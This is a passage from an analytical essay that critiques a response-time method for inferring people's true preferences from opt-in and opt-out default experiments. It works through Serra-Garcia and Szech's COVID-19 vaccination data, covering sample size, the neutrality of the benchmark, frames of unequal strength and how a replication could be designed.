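|---|---|---|
| Opt-in, observed | 34.2% | |
| Opt-out, observed | 30.3% | |
| No default, observed | 33.5% | |
| Predicted from response times | 33.8% | 0.3 points |
| Predicted by averaging | 32.3% | 1.2 points |
| Predicted by Goldin and Reck's formula | 31.5% | 2.0 points |

Goldin and Reck's formula divides the 30.3% who refused under opt-out by the sum of that share and the 65.8% who accepted under opt-in.

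The predictions also differ about which default is better. Both defaults produce the same majority choice, but Benkert and colleagues compare them by how many of the people swayed by the default get what they want. The defaults sway about 3.9 people in every 100. By the standard of the no-default group, about 3.2 of these prefer to stay unvaccinated and 0.7 prefer the vaccine, so opt-in suits more of them.

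Finding the better default in this sense only requires knowing whether the true share is above or below the midpoint of the two observed shares, here 32.25%. The response-time estimate is above the midpoint and correctly indicates opt-in, while Goldin and Reck's estimate is below it and indicates opt-out. Averaging the two observed shares always produces a tie because their average is the midpoint.

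Benkert and colleagues drew 5,000 new pairs of default groups from the data, with replacement, to see how much the predictions vary, and compared each prediction with the original 33.5%. The response-time estimate was closest in 56.7% of these samples, Goldin and Reck's in 22.5% and the average in 20.8%. In 2,743 of the samples, 33.5% lay between the two default shares, so one could tell which default suited more of the people who were swayed. The response-time estimate identified the right default in 65.8% of these, compared with 33.8% for Goldin and Reck's formula and 50% for a coin toss.

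### How much the response times contributed

Some of this success would have occurred even if the response times contained no information. If the people who followed each default had the same spread of response times, the equation would reduce to

s = p_f(x, y) / [p_f(x, y) + p_g(y, x)].

For the vaccination data, this gives 0.342/(0.342 + 0.697), or 32.9%, which is 0.6 percentage points from the no-default share and closer than either alternative estimate. Using the actual response times raised the estimate to 33.8%, which reduced the error only to 0.3 points.

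Compared with the average, Goldin and Reck's formula always gives an estimate further from one half, while the equation with uninformative response times gives one closer to one half. In this experiment, the no-default share happened to lie on the side of the average nearer one half. On a question where it lay on the other side, uninformative response times would make the estimate worse than the average.

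Far fewer than half of participants refused the vaccine under either default, so Goldin and Reck's formula favours the default with fewer refusals in practically every sample. The formula had a success rate of 33.8%, so always choosing the default with more refusals would have been right about 66.2% of the time, slightly more often than the 65.8% for response times. Nobody had a reason to adopt that rule in advance, but because it did slightly better, the resampling doesn't show that response times helped to choose the default.

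Noise in the response times pushes the estimate towards the value it would have if those times carried no information. In the privacy example, that value is 0.65/(0.65 + 0.60), or 52%, so very noisy times would give an estimate near 52% whether the true share was 58% or 46%. Benkert and colleagues prove that some conclusions still hold under this kind of noise, but the case they work through is an inequality that has to hold at every response time. Noise that blurs both sides of an inequality equally can leave it true but still move the crossing point used in this method.

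### Whether the experiment was large enough

The percentages in Serra-Garcia and Szech's online appendix are consistent with groups of 219 people under opt-in, 205 under opt-out and 191 with no default. With groups this size, the standard errors are large compared with the differences the test has to detect.

| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Unvaccinated share under opt-in | 34.2% | 3.2 points |
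| Unvaccinated share under opt-out | 30.3% | 3.2 points |
| Unvaccinated share with no default | 33.5% | 3.4 points |
| Effect of changing the default | 3.9 points | 4.5 points |
| No-default share minus the midpoint of the other two | 1.25 points | 4.1 points |

The three predictions differ by at most 2.3 percentage points, less than one standard error of the share they are meant to predict. The 95% confidence interval for that share, about 27% to 40%, includes all three.

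If three fewer of the 191 people in the no-default group had refused the vaccine, the benchmark would have been 31.9%. Response times would then have given the worst of the three predictions, and opt-out would have been the better default. The actual result is consistent with the response-time method working well, but it would be almost as likely if averaging were correct.

Resampling does not solve this problem, because Benkert and colleagues kept the benchmark fixed at 33.5% in every sample. They explain that each participant saw only one version, so they could not resample the same people across all the groups. But they could have resampled the benchmark group separately, and its error is the largest of the three. The resampling shows how the predictions would vary if the true share were exactly 33.5%, but the true share is unknown. The default effect is also so small that it should change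 sign in about a fifth of the samples. In those samples, they treat opt-in as the frame that favours vaccination.

Serra-Garcia and Szech planned groups of 200 to have an 80% chance of detecting a default effect of 12 percentage points, three times the effect they found in the first wave. Five weeks later, they added 929 people. Their earlier working paper, *Choice Architecture and Incentives Increase COVID-19 Vaccine Intentions and Test Demand* (2021), reports an effect of 6.8 points across both waves and all the payments offered, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 12.4. So the default probably affects people's answers, though the first wave alone is too small to show it.

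In the larger data set, after adjusting for age, gender, ethnicity and income, Serra-Garcia and Szech found that vaccine acceptance was 6.7 percentage points higher under opt-out than under opt-in, and 4.2 points higher with no default than under opt-in. The no-default group was therefore about three-fifths of the way from opt-in to opt-out, compared with less than one-fifth in the first wave. By the same reasoning as before, opt-out would now be the better default. Payments change who is close to indifferent, so this is not an exact replication, and the standard errors of nearly three points leave the order of the groups uncertain. But the result does not support the first wave's conclusion that opt-in was better.

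Random assignment also left the opt-out group about three and a half years older than the others. In Serra-Garcia and Szech's regressions, each additional year of age lowers the intention to get vaccinated by about 0.2 points. The age gap alone could have raised refusals under opt-out by nearly a point, as much as the difference between the estimate from averaging and the one from Goldin and Reck's formula.

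### Whether the benchmark was neutral

A larger no-default group would not help if its version of the question favoured one answer. The wordings were:

| Group | What participants imagined | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | They can schedule an appointment | "Leave as is and not receive the vaccine", or opt in |
| Opt-out | Someone has scheduled an appointment for them | "Leave as is and receive the vaccine", or opt out |
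| No default | They can schedule an appointment | Receive the vaccine, or not receive it |

The no-default version has the same premise as the opt-in version. If people are more willing to get vaccinated when they already have an appointment, the no-default share will be close to the opt-in share whatever people prefer, and any method that errs toward the opt-in share will look accurate. Having an appointment also saves people the trouble of making one, so the premise may change the options themselves as well as their presentation.

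Serra-Garcia and Szech ran similar experiments in which people chose between a gift card and either an antibody test or an air quality monitor. They used eight gift card values for each product. In 6 of these 16 comparisons, the share who chose the product when there was no default fell outside the range between the opt-in and opt-out shares. For example, 13% chose the monitor over a $90 gift card under opt-in, 17% under opt-out and 21% with no default.

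With about 200 people per group, these cases could be due to chance, and they are not independent because the same people answered all eight questions about a product. If some are real, the response-time method can't reproduce them, because its estimate always lies between the two default shares. They would also mean that either the no-default version has an effect of its own or the two defaults don't distort choices in opposite directions.

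### When the frames push unequally

The method goes wrong in a predictable way if one frame is stronger. Suppose f adds a to everyone's D and g subtracts b. People who choose x under f with a lead of v have an undistorted difference of v − a, and people who choose y under g with the same lead have one of b − v. The two counts add up to the whole population when v − a equals b − v, at v = (a + b)/2. The person whom the method treats as indifferent then has a true difference of

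(b − a)/2.

Let x be staying unvaccinated. If opt-in adds 0.2 to its appeal and opt-out subtracts 0.6, the dividing line is at 0.2 instead of zero. The method then counts everyone who prefers to stay unvaccinated by less than 0.2 as preferring the vaccine, and so underestimates s. If many people are close to indifferent, even a small difference in strength between the two frames could reverse the estimated majority preference.

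An analyst cannot tell from the two default groups whether the frames are equally strong. Whenever f raises the share choosing x, the equation has a solution between the two observed shares, even if one frame is stronger than the other. The assumption of equal strength therefore needs some other justification.

In the vaccination experiment, the two frames may not have equally strong effects. Participants could take a booked appointment as a sign that a doctor or employer recommends the vaccine, but they are unlikely to take the lack of one as a sign that anyone recommends against it. Gonçalves (2024) finds that incentives in favour of one option change choices more when a problem is more complex. If frames work similarly, a default that makes the choice harder to think through could have a stronger effect than the opposite default.

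The strength of a default can also vary from person to person. Serra-Garcia and Szech used a machine-learning method called a causal forest to predict who would respond most to the opt-out wording. They estimated an effect of 11 points in the more responsive half of the sample and 3 points in the other half. People in the more responsive half trusted the vaccine less, rated Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic more highly, and thought it more likely that they had already had COVID-19.

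This matters because the method assumes that the group who choose x most quickly under f is the same size as the group who truly prefer x. Someone who mildly prefers the vaccine but is easily swayed could refuse it under opt-in faster than someone who really doesn't want it but hardly notices the default. The estimate is still correct if equal numbers of people are miscounted in each direction. It becomes biased if the people who are easily swayed mostly prefer the same option, as these results suggest they might.

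Equal distortion is also not enough if people answer more slowly under one frame. In the privacy example, suppose the opt-in form takes two seconds longer to read, so every refusal under opt-in comes two seconds later. After six seconds, 58 customers have shared but only 35 have refused, a total of 93. The total now reaches 100 after a little over seven seconds, and the estimate rises from 58% to about 61%, although nobody's preferences or choices have changed. Dividing by baseline times doesn't correct for this delay.

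### When the better default is not the one that suits more people

Even a perfect estimate of s shows only how many of the people swayed by the defaults would prefer each option, not how strongly they would prefer it. Suppose 100 people follow whichever default they get. Eighty prefer x by 0.1 units of utility, and 20 prefer y by 0.9. The 20 lose a total of 18 units if x is the default, while the 80 lose a total of 8 if y is. If different people's utilities can be compared, y is the better default on average, even though fewer people prefer it.

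Which default is better also depends on the effort of the people who reject it. In the vaccination experiment, opt-in gave about 2.5 more people in every 100 the option they preferred than opt-out did, assuming the no-default group's choices reflect true preferences. But about 66 in 100 had to act to get the vaccine under opt-in, compared with 30 who had to act to refuse it under opt-out. If the effort of acting offsets more than about 7% of what a person swayed by the default gains from getting their preferred option, the effort of the additional 36 people outweighs the benefit to the 2.5.

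Why people follow the default therefore matters. If they follow it because switching is a real burden, that burden must be larger than what they would gain by switching, and opt-out would easily be the better default in this example. If they follow it because they don't notice the alternative, switching may take almost no effort, and the number of people who end up with the wrong option matters more. Choices and response times can be the same in both cases.

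Benkert and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison leaves out people who don't respond to the default, as well as the effects of vaccination on others. A person who stays unvaccinated may infect someone else, so a public health agency could reasonably prefer opt-out even if most of the people the default sways would rather not be vaccinated. An opt-out policy also has drawbacks, such as missed appointments. None of this affects the estimate of s, but any of it could change which default a government should choose.

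### What a decisive replication would need

A repeat of the vaccination experiment would need much larger groups. To have an 80% chance of confirming that the no-default share is 1.25 points above the midpoint, a researcher would need about 17,000 people in each of the three groups. If the true share were three points from the midpoint, about 2,900 per group would be enough. A question on which the default has a large effect would therefore be a better choice, because the true share can be further from the midpoint. Serra-Garcia and Szech found that the default changed demand by about 10 points for the antibody test and 14 for the air quality monitor.

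An accurate prediction on a single question would still not show that the response times made it accurate. The researcher should use many questions, including some where the no-default share is closer to one half than the average is and some where it is further away. Uninformative response times always move the estimate towards one half, so they would improve the estimate on some questions and worsen it on others. The researcher could also shuffle the response times at random among everyone who followed either default and repeat the predictions. If the real times contain useful information, they should predict clearly better than the shuffled times across the whole set of questions.

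The no-default benchmark also needs checking. For vaccination, a researcher could ask half the no-default group to imagine that they already have an appointment and the other half to imagine that they can make one, then give both halves the same two plainly worded answers. If the halves chose differently, the researcher would know that the premise affects choices even without a preset answer, and could compare each default with the no-default version that shares its premise.

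The method could be tested without a neutral frame by using choices with a known right answer. In an experiment like Duffy and Smith's, participants could earn more by picking the longer of two lines, with one line preset as the answer. The researcher would know on what share of trials the left-hand line was longer, and could strengthen one default to see whether the estimate shifted as the formula predicts. The method could work with lines and still fail with vaccines or pensions, where people may take the default as advice. But if it failed with lines, where the researcher controls the strength of both defaults, there would be little reason to trust it in choices where nobody can check the answer.
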